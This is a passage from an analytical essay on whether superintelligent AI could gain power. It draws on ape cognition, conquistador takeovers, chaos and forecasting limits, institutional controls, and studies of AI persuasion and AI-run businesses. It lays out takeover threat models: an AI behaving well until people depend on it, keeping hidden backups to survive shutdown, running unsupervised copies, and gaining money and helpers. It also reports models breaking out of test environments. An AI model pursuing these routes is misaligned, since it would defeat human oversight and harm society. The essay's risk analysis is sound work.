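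A population can lose such knowledge as well. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors were no less intelligent than before, but they went without both for about forty years, until other Inuit arrived and taught them again.

An experiment by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2007, supports part of Henrich's account. The team gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between cups, judging which of two amounts was larger or using a stick to reach food. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right and the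 orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half as many.

At this age, humans stand out from other apes mainly in their ability to learn from and communicate with others. But a human ran every test, which may have favoured the children on the social tests, and most of the growth in children's reasoning was still to come. An adult human would also outdo any chimpanzee on the physical tests, though adults have had years of teaching.

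David Chapman, who has a doctorate in AI, takes the argument further in *Better without AI* (2023). He says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, that technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and that the industrial revolution owed almost nothing to a rise in innate intelligence. He is surely right about the industrial revolution, which happened far too quickly for evolution to have made people more intelligent. But his claim about chimpanzees is too strong. Tens of thousands of years before farming, people had fire, spears, sewn clothing and boats, and had spread from Africa to Australia and the Arctic, while chimpanzees stayed in African forests and woodland.

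Culture, in turn, works only with the right kind of mind. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee named Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to use a spoon and obey simple requests, but she never learned to talk. The boy began to copy her barks. Gua had access to the same culture as the boy but could take in much less of it.

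The species comparison therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Bostrom's analogy suggests. A difference in intelligence, especially in social learning, let humans accumulate knowledge, and the accumulated knowledge of large populations gave them their power over gorillas. A lone human with no training would have little power over a gorilla. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because language models learn from a large part of what humanity has written and so start with accumulated knowledge of the kind that Burke and Wills lacked.

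### Small forces that seized large states

Some groups have also taken over states many thousands of times their size, despite having no authority there. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, examined three cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Around 1510, Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, including Malacca, which he took with about a thousand men.

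Kokotajlo argues that these men had an advantage over their opponents in technology and in strategic and diplomatic cunning, but not a vast one. They also knew little about the places they invaded and quarrelled violently among themselves. He infers that a small AI-led takeover is less implausible than people tend to think.

Technology clearly helped the Spanish. At Cajamarca, where Pizarro took Atahualpa prisoner, steel armour and horses let a small force kill thousands of the emperor's mostly unarmed followers. But technology alone was not enough for Cortés to hold the Aztec capital. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove him out and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned to besiege the city, tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other peoples hostile to the Aztecs did most of the fighting. Cortés had no right to command them and had won them over through interpreters. He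 did not even have lawful authority on his own side, since he had sailed against the orders of the governor of Cuba.

Disease and luck explain much of the rest. Smallpox swept through the Aztec capital between the two attacks and killed the new emperor. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father, and the Inca civil war that followed had only just ended when Pizarro arrived. When critics pressed him on this, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion may hold only in times of chaos and disruption. The objection applies less to the Portuguese case, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. But Afonso took ports and sea routes and never ruled a large inland empire, and his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

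Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, and only four of them lived to reach Mexico. An estimate of a small force's odds should include failed expeditions like this one.

There is no reason to think that the Spaniards were innately more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas, so these conquests don't show that greater intelligence wins empires. The two sides did have different knowledge. Pizarro knew how Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor Moctezuma hostage, while Atahualpa had apparently never heard of Mexico. The conquests also show that authority can change hands quickly. After Pizarro captured Atahualpa, the Incas kept obeying their emperor's orders and filled a room with gold for his ransom. Patel is right that power depends on getting many people to cooperate, but the conquerors got strangers to cooperate within months,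 through alliances and force.

### From people to machines

Patel's critics make three replies. One is that differences between people are too small to show what a superintelligence could do. A reader of Patel's blog asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president, and whether ten more points would make Trump better at achieving his goals. If intelligence matters over that range, it may still matter at the top, even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. This is a fair objection to any confident claim that superintelligence would be weak, but it gives just as little support to the opposite claim, because data on Swedish conscripts can't show what happens far beyond the human range. The comparison with apes involves a bigger difference, but it doesn't separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of language, culture and population size.

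Another reply is that political talent is cognitive too. Politicians have to predict how voters, rivals and generals will react, and an AI that was better than people at nearly all cognitive work would be better at this as well. One response to Patel's essay imagines an AI with a great physicist's grasp of theory and Trump's intuition for people. The Swedish figures only partly fit this reply, since the correlation between cognitive and leadership scores was 0.34, which means the two are related but far from the same. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the psychologists saw each man's test result before the interview and assessed leadership only in men who had scored 5 or more.

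Social skill can win authority, but the two are different. At noon on 20 January 2021, Trump lost command of the American armed forces, though his mental abilities had not changed. He regained it four years later, after persuading more than 77 million people to vote for him. This was possible only because the law allowed him to stand again.

The last reply accepts Patel's point about groups but uses it to argue against him. Another reader of Patel's essay observed that a single person on the savannah is weak and a large group is strong. But a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it learns. Patel seems to expect something similar. In his introduction to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he describes future AI systems that "swamp humans in population size and cognitive power". Copies would still have to work well together, and they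 might share the same blind spots. But if intelligence brings power mainly to large groups that cooperate, an AI that can run as thousands of copies is in a much better position than Trevithick was. Patel's forecast of automated firms that outcompete everyone else describes AI systems gaining power this way, without any one of them needing to be a genius at politics.

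## What limits what intelligence can achieve?

Thousands of cooperating copies of an AI would still meet problems that better reasoning can't solve. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could predict the whole future with certainty. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, Heninger and Johnson (2023) say people often assume that a superintelligence would have practically unbounded abilities. They dispute this, and looked for tasks that no intellect could do well.

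### Chaos and the forecast horizon

The weather is chaotic, which means that a small error in measuring it today grows exponentially as the forecast runs forward. If the error starts at δ, then after t days it is about δ × e^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches some larger size Δ, and solving for that moment gives the forecast horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

- T is how far ahead a useful forecast can reach.
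- δ is the error in the first measurement.
- Δ is the largest error the forecaster can tolerate.
- λ is the rate at which errors grow, known as the Lyapunov exponent.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If errors double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day. If the initial measurements are 32 times more accurate than the forecast needs to be, the error can double five times before it matters, so a forecaster can forecast ten days ahead. Instruments a thousand times better allow about ten more doublings, which extend the forecast by only about twenty days. A useful forecast a year ahead would need measurements more than 10^53 times better than the original ones.

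Intelligence can help someone build better instruments, but the length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of their precision, and λ, the rate at which errors grow, depends only on the weather. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict than this example suggests, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit of weather forecasting at about ten days, beyond which the best guide is the average weather of past years.

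*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a case where the laws of motion are simple and fully known. A ball moves without friction among three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it strikes the curved post at a different angle, leaves in a different direction and strays further on its way to the next post. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least 5 (2L/R, where L is the gap between posts and R is their radius).

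After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, and the ball may miss the next post. Aiming more precisely than that can't help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain the more exactly its position is fixed. By the same arithmetic, a player who could aim to within a tenth of a millimetre could foresee about three bounces, and one who could aim a million times more precisely could foresee only about nine more.

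### Control without prediction

Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that experts catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flipper, which keeps it out of the chaotic part of the table. In a discussion of *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool gets into avoidable situations that demand genius. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos proves too much, because the same argument with "humans" in place of "superintelligence" would show that people can't carry out plans either.

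Frequent correction also reduces the need for long-range prediction. In the weather example, an error grows 32-fold in ten days but only by about 40% in one day, so someone who could measure and adjust the weather daily would only have to cancel that 40%. A cyclist stays upright by making constant corrections, without knowing where the bicycle will be in a minute. AI Impacts accepts that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, provided they keep adjusting what they do. Its *Chaos in Humans* (2023) applies the same condition to people, who may be controllable even where they are unpredictable, as long as corrections come faster than errors grow.

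Chaos limits an AI most when it has few means. AI Impacts describes a story in which a sealed-off AI says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories that kill everyone. No intellect could plan that, because the uncertainty would become too great within a few steps. To keep the plan on course, the AI would have to watch each step and act again, which a sealed-off AI can't do.

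AI Impacts also reports that chaotic activity in neurons can become unpredictable in less than a second. It infers that a superintelligence could not find the perfect words by testing sentences on a simulation of its listener's brain. But swindlers deceive people without simulating their brains. They send thousands of people a message that seems to come from their bank, knowing that some will reply.

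In a contest, an AI would only have to predict better than its opponents. In June 1944, Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel. German forecasters missed it, and Field Marshal Rommel was at home for his wife's birthday when the invasion began. The Allies had more weather reports from the Atlantic, so their better forecast came at least as much from their means as from their skill.

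The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed forecasts fail and people rely on rules of thumb. They cite the Swedish intelligence scores, on which doctors do better than mayors, and conclude that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this conclusion is probably false, because finding good rules of thumb is also hard and intelligence still gives some advantage in chaotic situations.

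### Facts that need experiments

Other facts are predictable, but only after someone has done the experiment. In 2008 Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used "thinkism" to mean the belief that enough intelligence could by itself solve problems like cancer and ageing. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how the body ages just by reading everything in print and thinking about it, because many of the necessary facts are not in print. Cells take time to divide, and a trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes at least five years.

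In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the related argument that AI develops more slowly when it has to learn from risky real-world experience. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes could kill. Narayanan and Kapoor expect knowledge about drugs or economic policy to grow slowly too, because societies will not let AI developers experiment on people as fast as they like.

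Good design can greatly reduce the number of experiments needed and the time they take. Suppose exactly one of a thousand bottles is poisoned, and a test takes a month to show whether a sample contains poison. Testing the bottles one after another could take 83 years. A cleverer tester mixes samples from half the bottles, tests the mixture to learn which half contains the poisoned one, and keeps halving, which takes ten months. An even cleverer tester gives each bottle a different ten-digit number made of 0s and 1s, and tests ten mixtures at once, one for each digit, each containing samples from all the bottles with a 1 in that place. After a month, the ten results give the number of the poisoned bottle. Nine tests would not be enough, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 bottles. No tester, however clever, could have the answer in a week, because each test takes a month.

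In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold began to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Measuring one protein's shape often took months or years, so the predictions made a great many future experiments unnecessary. But AlphaFold had learned to make these predictions from roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

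Eliezer Yudkowsky claimed far more in *That Alien Message*, also from 2008. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Perhaps it would, but it would also be considering other theories. General relativity predicted how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and astronomers had to wait for an eclipse in 1919 to test the prediction.

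Real-world use can also reveal mistakes that don't show up in the data. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its maker tested it. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. A better reasoner might have noticed this flaw without harming any patients.

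Kelly's argument applies to new knowledge, but an AI that wanted power might be able to gain it using what people already know. Experiments also vary in speed, from testing a cure for ageing, which takes years, to guessing a password, which gives a result at once.

### Can institutions keep AI from gaining power?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but would concentrate on preventing AI systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. In their view, people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving such systems good motives, because they assume that nobody can stop the systems from gaining that power.

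Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do this partly because people will be using AI too. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looked less secure by the spring of 2026. According to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute, language models were forecasting better than the typical member of the public but worse than the best human forecasters, and would catch up with the best in mid-2027 if progress continued in a straight line. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than copy the computer's moves. They regard chess as unusual because it rewards speed. But AlphaFold beat earlier methods at a task where fast reactions were no help, so speed can't be the whole explanation.

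Their other reason is that there are many ways to control an AI. A firm could give an AI that pays its bills access to one account, cut it off automatically when spending passes a limit, and allow only payments that the bank can reverse. If a person had to approve every action instead, they would end up approving everything without looking, or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival. Organisations also test systems on small jobs before trusting them with large ones. Nobody would put a robot in charge of a factory if it had stolen paperclips when told to fetch them as quickly as possible.

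In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that controlling AI without perfecting its motives "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That was too confident, given that OpenAI's models have since broken out of a test environment and into another company's computers. Giving AI small jobs first is also a weak safeguard against a system that behaves well until it has enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by using other AI systems to detect it and by examining a system's inner workings.

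### AI as a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi think the limits are more fundamental and lie in the work that institutions do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, published in May 2026, they compare AI to markets and bureaucracies. They build on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), in which Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argued that large models are better understood as a way for people to use information that others have gathered than as intelligent agents.

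All these technologies make a complicated world manageable by summarising it, and every summary leaves something out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators then mixed just enough good wheat into poorer wheat to sell it all at the better grade, at the farmers' expense. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to deceive AI systems as well, by writing documents to influence those systems' reports.

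They also argue that much of government consists of trade-offs with no correct answer. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. A better planner might have made more steel, but no calculation could show how to divide it between tanks and tractors until someone had decided how much each mattered. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht: "you can't optimize a trade-off".

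This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could govern to everyone's satisfaction, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could govern to suit itself. A dictator who cares only about tanks can order tanks, and an AI could settle the trade-off just as simply by following its own goals. It would still need accurate information from people with reasons to lie to it, unless its own copies reported to it instead.

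Farrell and Shalizi add that statistical models sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to do well on common ones, so they may do badly on anything truly new. The proofs of 2026 count against a strong version of this claim. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems, used a completely new construction. The claim is more plausible for models used in welfare offices, where there is no proof checker to reject a bad decision about an unusual family.

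Institutions can restrain AI only while people keep them. Farrell and Shalizi say that speculation about AI that could match people at every task helped inspire the effort by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency to cut back the American civil service. Shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked someone close to the project whether dismissing so many experts would harm national security. The person replied that such AI would arrive in 2026, and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. People had begun to plan for a government without its experts before any AI had shown it could replace them. Competition between firms can also push people to remove checks that slow them down.

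### Proofs and productivity in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if its capabilities advance quickly. They compare it with electricity, which did not show up in productivity figures for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their factories around production lines. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

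Events in 2026 allow a first test of this view. On 6 October, OpenAI released the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in *The Mathocalypse*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous result of all, was made with AI and followed in November, as did what the researcher Sophie Huiberts called solutions to the two big open problems in optimisation. That same month, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years.

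Narayanan and Kapoor's view passes this test, since AI reached the top of mathematics without any visible jump in productivity. That should make us less confident that great intellectual ability would quickly transform the whole economy. But mathematics is the field where the limits on intelligence matter least. A mathematician needs no laboratory or weather forecast, and a computer can check a finished proof without anyone's permission. The proofs are therefore evidence of how far AI can go where these obstacles are absent.

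The comparison is also weak because the productivity figure covers the summer, which ended before OpenAI released the first of these proofs. Most of the results have no immediate commercial use. Even the new method for linear programming, a technique that firms use to plan routes and schedules, competes with older methods that already solve most practical cases quickly. No one knows how fast productivity would have grown without AI, so some of the 2.1% may be due to it. Axios reported in November that the economy as a whole grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but that partly reflects spending on building AI, not the benefits of using it.

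A technology can greatly change how people work and still have only a small effect on productivity. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan noted that most office work came to be done over the internet, yet measured productivity rose little as a result. Many firms still could not operate for a day without it. If AI follows the same course, people could come to depend on it heavily while measured productivity hardly changes.

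Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself, although they expect the main obstacles to lie outside the technology, where better design can't remove them. In their newsletter in May 2026, they also acknowledged that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise its wards around a new system, but an attacker can use that system to break into the hospital's computers on the day it comes out.

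## How could an AI without authority gain power?

A superintelligence that wanted power but held no office, owned nothing and had no legal rights would have to gain it some other way, perhaps by persuading people, earning money or breaking into computers.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

Bostrom, who made the comparison with gorillas, also gave the best-known account of how an AI might take over. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his book, summarises the six "cognitive superpowers" that he thought would matter most:

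- Intelligence amplification: making itself more intelligent.
- Strategising: achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation: winning support and persuading people to let it out of their control.
- Hacking: stealing computers, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research: inventing weapons and means of surveillance.
- Economic productivity: earning money to spend on everything else.

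An ability counts as a superpower only if it greatly exceeds the combined ability of the rest of the world. An AI that hacks better than any one person does not qualify if the world's security engineers, using their own AI tools, can keep it out. But an AI could use one superpower to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research but very bad at dealing with people could give itself social skills.

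In Bostrom's story, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. It gradually takes over that work and becomes far more intelligent. It then prepares in secret while behaving well, and finally acts in the open. By then it needs a "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether a technology is enough to conquer the world depends on the opposition, since one that could have done so in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. It could have destroyed Soviet cities, but it is doubtful that it could have occupied and governed the Soviet Union.

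The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that Bostrom assumed much more intelligence would bring much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size gave humans enormous power. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, far more intelligent but not in control. This is a good objection to any argument from brain size alone, but it is weaker against the list of superpowers, because researchers can test an AI's persuasion, business sense and hacking directly.

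### A country of geniuses

Bostrom's story centres on one AI that leaps ahead of everyone. In Amodei's version, the advantage comes from numbers, speed and coordination. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing in about 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. These people represent copies of a single AI model, which can work separately or together. Each copy takes in information and acts 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Some could work on software or new technology while others specialise in cyber operations, diplomacy or statecraft.

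At ten times human speed, 50 million copies of an AI would do as much thinking in a year as 500 million people. But speed shortens only the part of a job spent thinking. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for deliveries and laboratory results, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast still needs just over half the original time. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world may limit the AI "geniuses" he describes. More copies could run more projects at once, but each project would still have to wait as long for its deliveries.

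Amodei thinks the best counterargument is that the geniuses would have no bodies. He answers that they could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and design and build robots. He also doubts that they would need to be physically present, because people already do much on behalf of others they have never met.

A general can move an army by telephone because soldiers obey the general's rank. An AI without authority would need to give people some other reason to obey.

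### Persuading people

An AI could gain power by persuasion if it could reach the right people and change what they do for long enough to matter. Two large studies in 2025 measured how much chatbots can change political opinions.

The larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. The average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. For one model, GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained a month later.

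In the other study, by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The conversations raised support for the AI's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, more than political advertising usually does. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. Roughly a third of the effect lasted a month. In Massachusetts, opinions on whether to legalise psychedelic drugs moved by more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer people had firm views.

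More intelligence has so far made AI only modestly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computing power in training made an AI about 1.6 points more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than half a point. The AI was most persuasive when it filled the conversation with factual claims.

AI can now beat human experts at persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set AI against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing, but the AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When professional fundraisers and an AI each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

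The AI's advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. It sent replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This fits Amodei's emphasis on speed better than the idea that the AI has superhuman insight into people. Its effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

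In all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Participants in Lin's study even knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 Americans to use a new AI assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

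The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, those effects would have meant shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. In the hidden group, 40% of people never saw the policy mentioned, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. An AI that wants to change public opinion may find it harder to get people to discuss an issue than to persuade them once they do.

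But an AI that wanted power might need to persuade only a few engineers or officials rather than the public, and some of them already talk to it all day about their work. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could persuade such a person to break the law or betray an employer.

### Earning money

With enough money, an AI could rent computers and hire people without having to persuade anyone to support its cause. It would need to control an account, earn more than it cost to run, and find people willing to do business with it.

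Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has put several of them in charge of real businesses. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic on *Project Vend*, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Anthropic later said the shop lost money, partly because mischievous employees talked the AI into selling them tungsten cubes at a large loss. For the second phase, they upgraded the shopkeeper and gave it an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and the shop began to make money.

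Running a business for the general public has proved harder. In April 2026 an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, opened a café in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000. According to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got permits for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a few employees, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 and taken in $5,700. According to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, the café still made fewer than ten sales on most days in November, and on many of those days the AI's running costs equalled or exceeded the takings.

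Newer models have not solved the problem. On 30 November, Andon Labs had three of the strongest models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a website and the ability to create more agents. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but it did not sell anything.

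This was a harsh test, since few human founders make a profit in three days and the rules banned unsolicited messages to customers. The results still support Patel's point that an AI can be superb at mathematics and poor at practical affairs. They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would presumably outdo the best people at business too.

An AI without authority might gain power by making money anonymously. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who published a design on an internet forum and became a multibillionaire. But Nakamoto's fortune has apparently gone unspent for more than a decade, so it is weak evidence that anonymous wealth brings power. Wealth also depends on other people recognising it. One reader of *Superintelligence 8* argued that governments would close the stock markets if an AI trader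 came to own a large share of the world's assets.

### Breaking into computers

An AI could gain access that nobody granted it by finding a weakness in a computer system and breaking in. This would give it lasting power only if the system controlled something valuable and the owner failed to notice the intrusion or recover from it.

AI systems can already find such weaknesses. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, 80,000 Hours describes how testers challenged Anthropic's Mythos Preview to get out of a restricted test environment and email a researcher, which it did.

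Turning an intrusion into control is harder than breaking in. In May 2017 the WannaCry program locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. The attackers collected only about $140,000, and they gained no say in how any hospital was run. A superintelligence might choose its targets better and stay hidden for longer. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a scenario in which one infects every computer in the world, including those that control nuclear weapons, and then forces humanity to bargain. But many important systems have no connection to the internet, and most weapons cannot fire until people act.

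### Making copies

To run a copy of itself, an AI needs the file that holds its trained parameters and enough suitable chips, and its developer already has both. 80,000 Hours expects companies to have strong reasons to run a human-level AI in huge numbers, perhaps hundreds of millions of copies. If the original had concealed a wish for power, the copies would share it. The AI would then have many allies running at its developer's expense, without having to steal any computers.

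Secret copies would be harder to run, because the strongest models need a lot of expensive hardware and its owner may wonder what it is doing. But a stored backup needs no chips until someone runs it, so a few hidden backups could let an AI survive being shut down.

Copies of an AI might also coordinate better than people. Human conspirators must find others who share their aims and then trust them not to talk, while copies of one AI might start with the same aims. But copies with different instructions and experiences could come to disagree, and a test that exposed one copy might expose them all.

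### Helpers and borrowed access

People already take orders from AI. According to *World's first AI store manager* (2026), Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco, and Luna signed a lease, negotiated with suppliers and hired staff. It later dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that the shop loses money but the staff are content.

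Luna's staff do lawful work for pay, and a company backs their employer. An AI that tried to seize power would need people to take much greater risks. The nearest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports experiments with 14,779 British adults. In one, a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, which suggests that an AI looking for helpers would do better to seek out sympathisers than to convert opponents. But signing a petition takes a minute, so the result may not extend to helping an AI overthrow a government, which could mean years in prison.

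*Superintelligence FAQ* argues that a superintelligent persuader should be able to do at least as much harm as Hitler, who used oratory to take over a continent. But Hitler needed more than oratory. He tried to seize power by force in Munich in 1923 and went to prison. He gained control of the German state only after the president made him chancellor in 1933.

The easiest way for an AI to gain power may be to use access that people have already granted. Andon Labs gave Luna money to spend, for example, so Luna did not have to hack a bank to get it. Companies have good commercial reasons to give AI more access as it becomes more useful, and they might do so even if it did not want power.

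Whoever grants an AI access can usually withdraw it. Andon Labs, for example, could quickly freeze Luna's account. But withdrawing access gets harder as people come to depend on a system. 80,000 Hours warns that if AI did most of the world's work, shutting it down could cause economic collapse. An AI that understood this could behave well until people depended on it too much to shut it down easily.

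### From a shop to a society

Luna's power over its staff is only local. A dismissed employee can sue, the city can close the shop, and Andon Labs can switch Luna off. Someone with local power still depends on courts, police and utilities that others control. Power over a society means being able to direct or defeat those institutions even when most people object.

All the successes measured so far are local. They might add up, since an AI could use the money it earns to rent computers and run copies of itself that earn more. Cortés began with a few hundred men and gained an empire through alliances. But larger gains also attract more attention and more opponents. An AI could own a hundred cafés without worrying anyone, but it would face opposition from governments if it tried to buy an army.

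### Multiplying the steps

To gain power over a society, an AI would probably have to succeed at several things in turn. Suppose there are five steps:

1. Run copies on computers that its developer does not supervise.
2. Gain money and helpers.
3. Avoid detection while it prepares.
4. Defeat organised resistance.
5. Keep its chips and electricity supply running afterwards.

If we assume, purely for illustration, that the AI has a 50% chance of success at each step and that the steps are independent, like coin tosses, its chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%.

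But the steps are unlikely to be independent, because an AI good enough to succeed at one is more likely to succeed at the others. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI is far ahead of its opponents. If it is, it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and otherwise it has a 10% chance. Taken alone, each step still has a 50% chance of success, but the chance of completing all five is now 0.5 × 0.9^5 + 0.5 × 0.1^5, or about 30%. An AI that completed the first step would probably be far ahead, so its chance at the second would be 82%.

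Retries also raise the chance of success. If each attempt at a step has an independent 50% chance of working, an AI that can make three attempts will succeed at least once 87.5% of the time.

| | One try at each step | Up to three tries at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 3% | 51% |
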